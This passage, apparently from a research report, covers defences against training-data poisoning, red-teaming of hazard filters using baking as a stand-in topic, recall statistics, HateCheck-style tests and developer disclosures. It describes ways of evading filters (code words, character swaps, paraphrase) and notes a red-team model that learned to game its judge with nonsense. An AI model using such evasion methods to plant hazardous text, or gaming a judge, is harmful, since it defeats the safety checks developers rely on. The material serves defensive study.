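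For these reasons, seeding is a poor choice for someone who wants help with a weapon soon. It is more plausible for someone patient who wants to affect many models or undermine a particular developer's safety claims. It is therefore most concerning for developers releasing a closed model whose safety case depends heavily on filtering. For open-weight models, fine-tuning and prompting are more urgent problems.

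### Defences that don't depend on reading the text

Checking the content of documents can't stop every kind of data poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. A developer can also judge a document by where it came from, how long it has existed and whether it has changed. These checks work equally well on plain, coded and encoded text because they don't depend on the wording.

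The simplest defense is to train only on trusted sources, such as established publishers and sites with active moderators. This would exclude most unknown websites, but also most of the data. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, the web corpus behind *Deep Ignorance*. Trust is also hard to define for so many sites. A reputable site may have an open comment section, and a domain can change owners. This approach would still admit much of the hazardous text that concerns developers, because that text is in scientific papers, whose publishers would be among the most trusted sources.

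A milder version would keep unknown sites but limit how many documents the corpus takes from each one. An attacker would then need many sites to plant more than a few pages. The limit would also remove good pages from large forums and reference sites unless the developer exempted those sites.

Developers could also check page histories for signs of planted text. If an old page about gardening suddenly gains a long section on an unrelated subject, the developer could leave out that section or send it for a closer check. This suits Wikipedia, which records every edit. It is much less useful on the open web because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a page can change completely for ordinary reasons. Checking histories also wouldn't catch a page that contained planted text from the start, and the developer would have to store and compare several versions of billions of pages.

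A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. The person who compiles a dataset publishes a checksum for each item, and anyone who downloads the item later recalculates it and discards the item if the two don't match. This stops an attacker from getting replacement images into the dataset through expired domains. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the image collections added checksums.

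The drawback is that harmless changes also alter the checksum. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, many of which had probably just been resized or compressed. A matching checksum also doesn't show that the original was safe, so a page that was hazardous when first crawled would still pass.

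For sites such as Wikipedia, the people who make the snapshots can give moderators more time. One way is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when a particular article's turn will come. If moderators take a time Δ to revert a bad edit and the whole snapshot takes a time *T*, the share of articles protected from a badly timed edit is about

1 − Δ ÷ *T*.

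With Δ at 2.5 hours and *T* at 24 hours, the result is about 90%. The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Another way is to delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits reverted from 50% to 90%. Neither method helps much with articles that hardly anyone watches, or with changes that look correct to a moderator.

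Most websites have no moderators to remove planted text, but a developer who filters a whole crawl could still benefit from waiting before using it. After six months, the developer can use a classifier that didn't exist when the writer tested the page, along with any examples of planted text that other people have found since. The drawback is that the training data will lack the last six months of information, unless the developer adds recent text from a smaller set of trusted sources.

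## How is a filter red-teamed, and how is worst-case recall estimated?

Red-teaming a document filter means trying to write documents that contain hazardous content but still pass. The testers can be people or language models, and the result is the share of their documents that the filter catches. A random audit is simpler, since someone just reads a sample of the real documents that passed and counts the hazardous ones. Audits help estimate average-case recall, but they provide very little information about text that a hostile writer has planted or might write in the future.

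### What a random audit can show

An audit that finds nothing still leaves room for many misses. If a share *p* of the passed documents are hazardous, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a reviewer reads 10,000 passed documents and finds no hazardous text, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share of passed documents is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the 410 million web documents in *Deep Ignorance* could still include up to about 123,000 hazardous ones.

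To turn this into recall, the developer also needs the number of hazardous documents that the filter removed. If that number is *C* and the filter missed at most *M*, then

recall ≥ *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*).

If the filter removed 100,000 hazardous documents and missed up to 123,000, its recall could be as low as 45%. To show that recall was at least 98%, the reviewer would have to read about 600,000 documents that the filter passed without finding a hazardous one. At a minute each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

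These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every hazardous document. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, perhaps because they are in code or another language, the bound doubles to 246,000.

A developer can find more misses in the same reading time by sampling more heavily where they are likely, such as among documents with exactly one blocklisted term or documents that scored just below the threshold. The developer then weights each group's result by the group's size.

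Planted pages can easily escape both kinds of audit. If 410 million documents include 250 planted pages, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.6% chance of containing even one. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of nearly 5 million. Checking documents that score near the threshold may not help, because a writer who has practised on a similar classifier will have aimed for a much lower score. The practical way to find out whether such pages would pass is to write some and run them through the filter.

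### A test protocol

A red-team test of a document filter could follow these steps, with baking as the stand-in topic:

1. Choose the stand-in topic and build a baking filter in the same way as the real one, with the same kinds of training data and the same rule for setting the threshold.
2. State the limits. List the kinds of rewriting that testers may use, what they know about the filter, and how many hours or attempts they get.
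3. Produce rewrites by several methods, using people, different language models and simple programs that alter characters.
4. Check that a reader can still answer questions about baking from each rewrite, and discard the ones that have lost their content.
5. Run the remaining rewrites through the whole pipeline and record recall separately for each category. Do the same with harmless documents in the same styles, to see what the filter removes by mistake.
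6. Keep some types of attack away from the filter's designers until the filter is final, then test those too.
7. Train a small model on the documents that got through, and ask it plain questions about baking.

Running a filter on test documents takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their entire corpus in about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. At that rate, one GPU classifies at least 12,000 documents an hour. Most of the work is in writing and checking the test documents.

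Automated writers need some supervision. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to write prompts that would draw toxic or false text from another. When they didn't reward variety, the first model wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", which drew no toxic text. In a filter test, a similar collapse could use up the whole test budget on one way of evading the filter.

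The same experiments show how an automated judge can fail. To elicit false statements, the researchers trained one classifier on 20,000 labelled statements from the target model and, for comparison, another on an existing collection of true and false claims. With the comparison classifier as judge, the writer learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled false. The classifier trained on the target model's statements worked better, partly because its labels included "neither true nor false". A model that rewrites baking pages could likewise learn to pass the judge with text that doesn't teach baking.

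### Does the rewrite still teach anything?

If a rewrite has lost its hazardous content, the filter is right to pass it, and counting it as a miss understates recall. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to write paraphrases and to judge whether each one kept the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the judge's precision was over 90% for closely matching pairs, so several in every hundred accepted paraphrases could still be bad. If a filter missed 5% of the accepted paraphrases, nearly all of those misses could be paraphrases that had lost the original meaning. They also used two smaller sets of paraphrases that people had written and checked.

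Comprehension questions are a stricter check. The testers could invent a bread recipe, so that nobody already knows its quantities and timings, and write ten questions about it. If readers answer nine correctly with the original recipe and two without it, the testers might accept only rewrites that let readers answer at least eight correctly.

The result depends on who reads the disguised text. A recipe written in gardening terms may baffle a stranger but be clear to someone who knows what the terms stand for, so the testers should report those two cases separately. The protocol ends by training a model on the text because what a model learns from it may differ from what either reader understands.

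That last step needs two comparison models, one trained without any baking documents and one trained on the unaltered originals. The testers can then calculate

share of knowledge that gets through = (score with survivors − score with none) ÷ (score with originals − score with none).

If the scores are 40% with the survivors, 30% with none and 80% with the originals, the share is (40 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 20%. A larger model might decode disguises that the small one can't, so the share could be higher for the model the developer plans to release.

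### How precise is the result?

Red-team tests are often small, so a recall figure should come with a confidence interval. For a measured recall *r* on *n* documents, one good approximation is the Wilson interval:

(*r* + *z*²÷2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)÷*n* + *z*²÷4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²÷*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Caught | Tested | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
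| 12 | 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 | 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 | 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 98 | 100 | 98% | 93% to 99% |

The formula treats every document as a separate trial, but rewrites of one recipe tend to pass or fail together. If testers make *m* rewrites of each source document and the results for the same source have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

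independent documents. With ten rewrites of each of ten recipes and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 rewrites are worth about 18, and the interval for 60% widens to between 38% and 79%. Using 100 different recipes would be much better.

Picking out the lowest-scoring category introduces another error. Suppose a filter's true recall is 80% in each of ten categories, and the testers try 20 documents in each. There is about a 60% chance that at least one category will score 65% or lower by luck. The testers should therefore retest the lowest-scoring category on new documents before they report its recall.

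### Why the lowest recall found is only an upper bound

Worst-case recall is a minimum over every permitted rewrite, and testers only ever try some of them. A minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so

lowest true recall among the rewrites tested ≥ worst-case recall.

If the filter catches 60 of 100 forum-style rewrites, its worst-case recall is probably no higher than 69%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. It could be much lower, such as 40% or 5%. More testing can lower this upper bound but can't establish a lower bound, because the next tester may think of a new kind of rewrite that the filter catches less often.

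A developer can sometimes prove a lower bound on worst-case recall for a very narrow set of rewrites. For example, if the only permitted change is swapping letters for look-alikes from a fixed table, and the filter reverses every swap before scoring, then every version of a text gets the same score, and worst-case recall over those swaps equals recall on the original texts. This proof doesn't extend to paraphrasing, because nobody has a comparable table of every possible paraphrase.

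Recall by category also doesn't show how many documents have at least one version that the filter misses. If testers rewrite each recipe in four ways, and the filter catches 90%, 85%, 80% and 60% of the respective versions, the share of recipes caught in all four versions is at most 60%. It could be as low as 15%, because the miss rates add up to 85% and each miss could fall on a different recipe. This share is the one that matters if the writer can choose a different rewrite for each document, so testers should record the source of each rewrite.

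Reporting how recall falls as testers spend more time is also useful. If the lowest recall found is 80% after ten hours, 70% after 50 and 60% after 200, it would probably fall further with more time. Ziegler and colleagues' measure, the time needed to find a new failure, serves the same purpose. If recall stops falling, the filter may be robust, or the testers may have run out of ideas.

The held-back attacks are a check on that. A filter that catches 95% of attacks of the types its designers prepared for, and 70% of attacks of the types they hadn't seen, will probably catch closer to 70% of the next new type. Once the designers have trained the filter on the held-back types, they need new ones to repeat the check.

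### HateCheck, a test made of named functions

Research on hate speech offers a good model for the categories. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a set of short test posts that each check one ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelt insult. They collected 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29. Of these, 18 involve hateful text and 11 involve harmless text that resembles it.

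Most of the posts come from templates with a blank for the name of a group, so the researchers could change the target without changing the rest of the text. They wrote 3,901 posts and had five annotators judge each one. They then dropped 173, including all posts from any template that had produced a disputed case, which left 3,728.

They tested four classifiers on the posts. Two were copies of the language model BERT that they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, and two were commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of posts each classifier labelled correctly, which for hateful posts is its recall.

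| Posts | Correct label | BERT, collection A | BERT, collection B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slurs | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Spaces added inside words | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Hateful statements negated | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
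| Criticism that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful posts | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless posts | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective's recall was 89.5% overall but ranged from 66% to 100%. It labelled nearly every harmless negated statement hateful, which suggests that it was responding more to words and phrases than to what the post meant. SiftNinja did well on harmless posts largely because it labelled almost everything harmless.

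Changing only the group that the template posts were about revealed another weakness. The BERT model trained on collection A correctly labelled 35% of the posts (hateful and harmless combined) when they were about women, but 69% to 74% when they were about any other group. A developer could test a baking filter in a similar way by changing only the kind of bread.

Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, so developers should also test on real posts. Their own posts average about nine words and mostly test one thing at a time. A version for document filters would need full-length pages, and some that combine several disguises. It might include pairs like these:

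| Ability tested | Filter should remove | Filter should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | A neighbour's chatty explanation of how to make a loaf | A neighbour's chatty explanation of how to repot a fern |
| Code names | A bread recipe in gardening words | Real advice on preparing a flower bed |
| Damaged text | A badly scanned bread recipe | A badly scanned review of a bakery |
| Mixed content | A novel that includes a complete recipe | A novel set in a bakery, with no recipe |

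### Later versions of the test

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. Because direct translation wasn't enough, it dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages, and redesigned the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 13,579 posts generated from templates and 19,802 written by language models. Native speakers checked 400 of the model-written posts, or about 2%. The test omits posts that mix languages, leaving them for later work, even though the paper describes such mixing as a frequent evasion tactic in the region.

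Newer language models have improved on some of the original tests much more than on others. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 missed 8% of hateful posts with added spaces, while Mistral missed 33% and Flan-T5 25%. But Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 94% of posts that quoted hate to criticise it, compared with 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5. Llama-3's high recall may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything on the subject, which is a good reason to test filters on pairs of hazardous and harmless documents.

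Who writes the test documents also matters. In *HateBench* (2025), Perspective correctly labelled 81.5% of harmless posts written by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. If one model writes every test document, the result might depend on how that model writes.

Some recent tests of guard models report recall separately for each type of risk. In one set of legal-domain tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a classifier called LLM Guard had an average recall of 61% across 12 categories, with 100% in three categories and 0% in four. Many of the reported values are simple fractions such as one third, which suggests that some categories had very few examples. If a category has three examples and the classifier misses all of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall still extends up to 56%.

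*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and reported confidence intervals.

### What developers disclose about their filters

OpenAI has disclosed little about how well its filters for weapons knowledge work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using a moderation tool and safety classifiers to remove several kinds of harmful data, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the description doesn't include a recall figure.

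A year later, OpenAI released two open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the developers reused GPT-4o's weapons filters, but again doesn't give the filters' recall. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, while the newer models' knowledge runs to June 2024. The filters therefore had to judge at least some text written after GPT-4o's data ended, so a recall figure measured for GPT-4o might not have applied to the newer models.

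*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. If the company chose the documents at random, this would have removed about half of the hazardous ones and half of the harmless ones. A fact stated in 20 documents before the cut would still appear in about ten.

OpenAI put more effort into attacking the finished model. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that the model still didn't reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This is useful evidence about the model, but it can't be used to calculate the filter's recall, because OpenAI didn't compare the model with an unfiltered version. OpenAI also let the model browse the web in biology tests, so a correct answer may not have come from the training data.

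Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published a comparison with and without filtering. It introduced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, the company removed data related to cybersecurity but kept general coding material. The released model scored 81.0% on a private test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

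The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved most tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed the data from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning, and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it probably kept anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

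The score could therefore drop only modestly even if the filter had very high recall on the data it examined. The model might also have worked out attacks from its general coding skill. Neither Reuters nor Maier reports a recall figure for the filter. Maier suggests that other developers publish the same kind of comparison. That would be a good start, and adding recall by category would help outsiders interpret it.

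| Release | Filtering disclosed | Filter's recall | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Classifiers for weapons and other harmful material | Not given with the description | Not given with the description |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | GPT-4o's weapons filters, and fewer biology documents | Not given with the description | Not given with the description |
| *Deep Ignorance* research models, 2025 | Full method and code | About 98% for the blocklist, mostly on papers and rewrites | Not tested |
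| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Cybersecurity data removed at two stages | Not reported | Not reported |
| Beam, November 2026 | General cleaning, with detection of individual harms left for later | No dedicated hazard filter to measure | No dedicated hazard filter to measure |

### Keeping the test documents secure

A successful red-team test produces documents that teach a subject clearly and pass the filter. If the subject is a real weapon, those documents are about as useful to a hostile actor as anything the filter was meant to remove, which is the main reason to use a harmless stand-in topic. The evasion methods may still work on dangerous subjects, so testers need to be careful with the harmless documents too.

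A developer may eventually want to confirm the results on some real hazardous text. A few people already permitted to handle such material could do this on offline computers. They could keep each document's category and score and delete the rewritten text.

Röttger and colleagues put all their test posts online. The possible misuse they discuss is researchers exaggerating a classifier's abilities, which is a sensible concern for a collection of short insults. Publishing the documents that beat a hazard filter would be much riskier, since a writer could copy what had worked. Even a table of recall by category would show that writer where to concentrate. Developers could reduce this risk by fixing the worst weaknesses before publishing the numbers, and by privately warning others who use the same filter.

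Secrecy makes the results harder to check. An outside organisation could solve this by holding the test documents and running each developer's filter on them. OpenAI did something comparable for its fine-tuning attacks. It gave METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang unpublished details of its datasets and methods, and acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from reviewers. Another option is to make researchers apply for access, as they already must for the collection of hazardous papers in WMDP.

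The testers also need to keep their documents off the open web. A crawler could collect them, and the filter would let them through, because the testers selected documents that evade it. If some leak, the testers can send other developers a checksum of each document, so the developers can find and delete exact copies without seeing the text.
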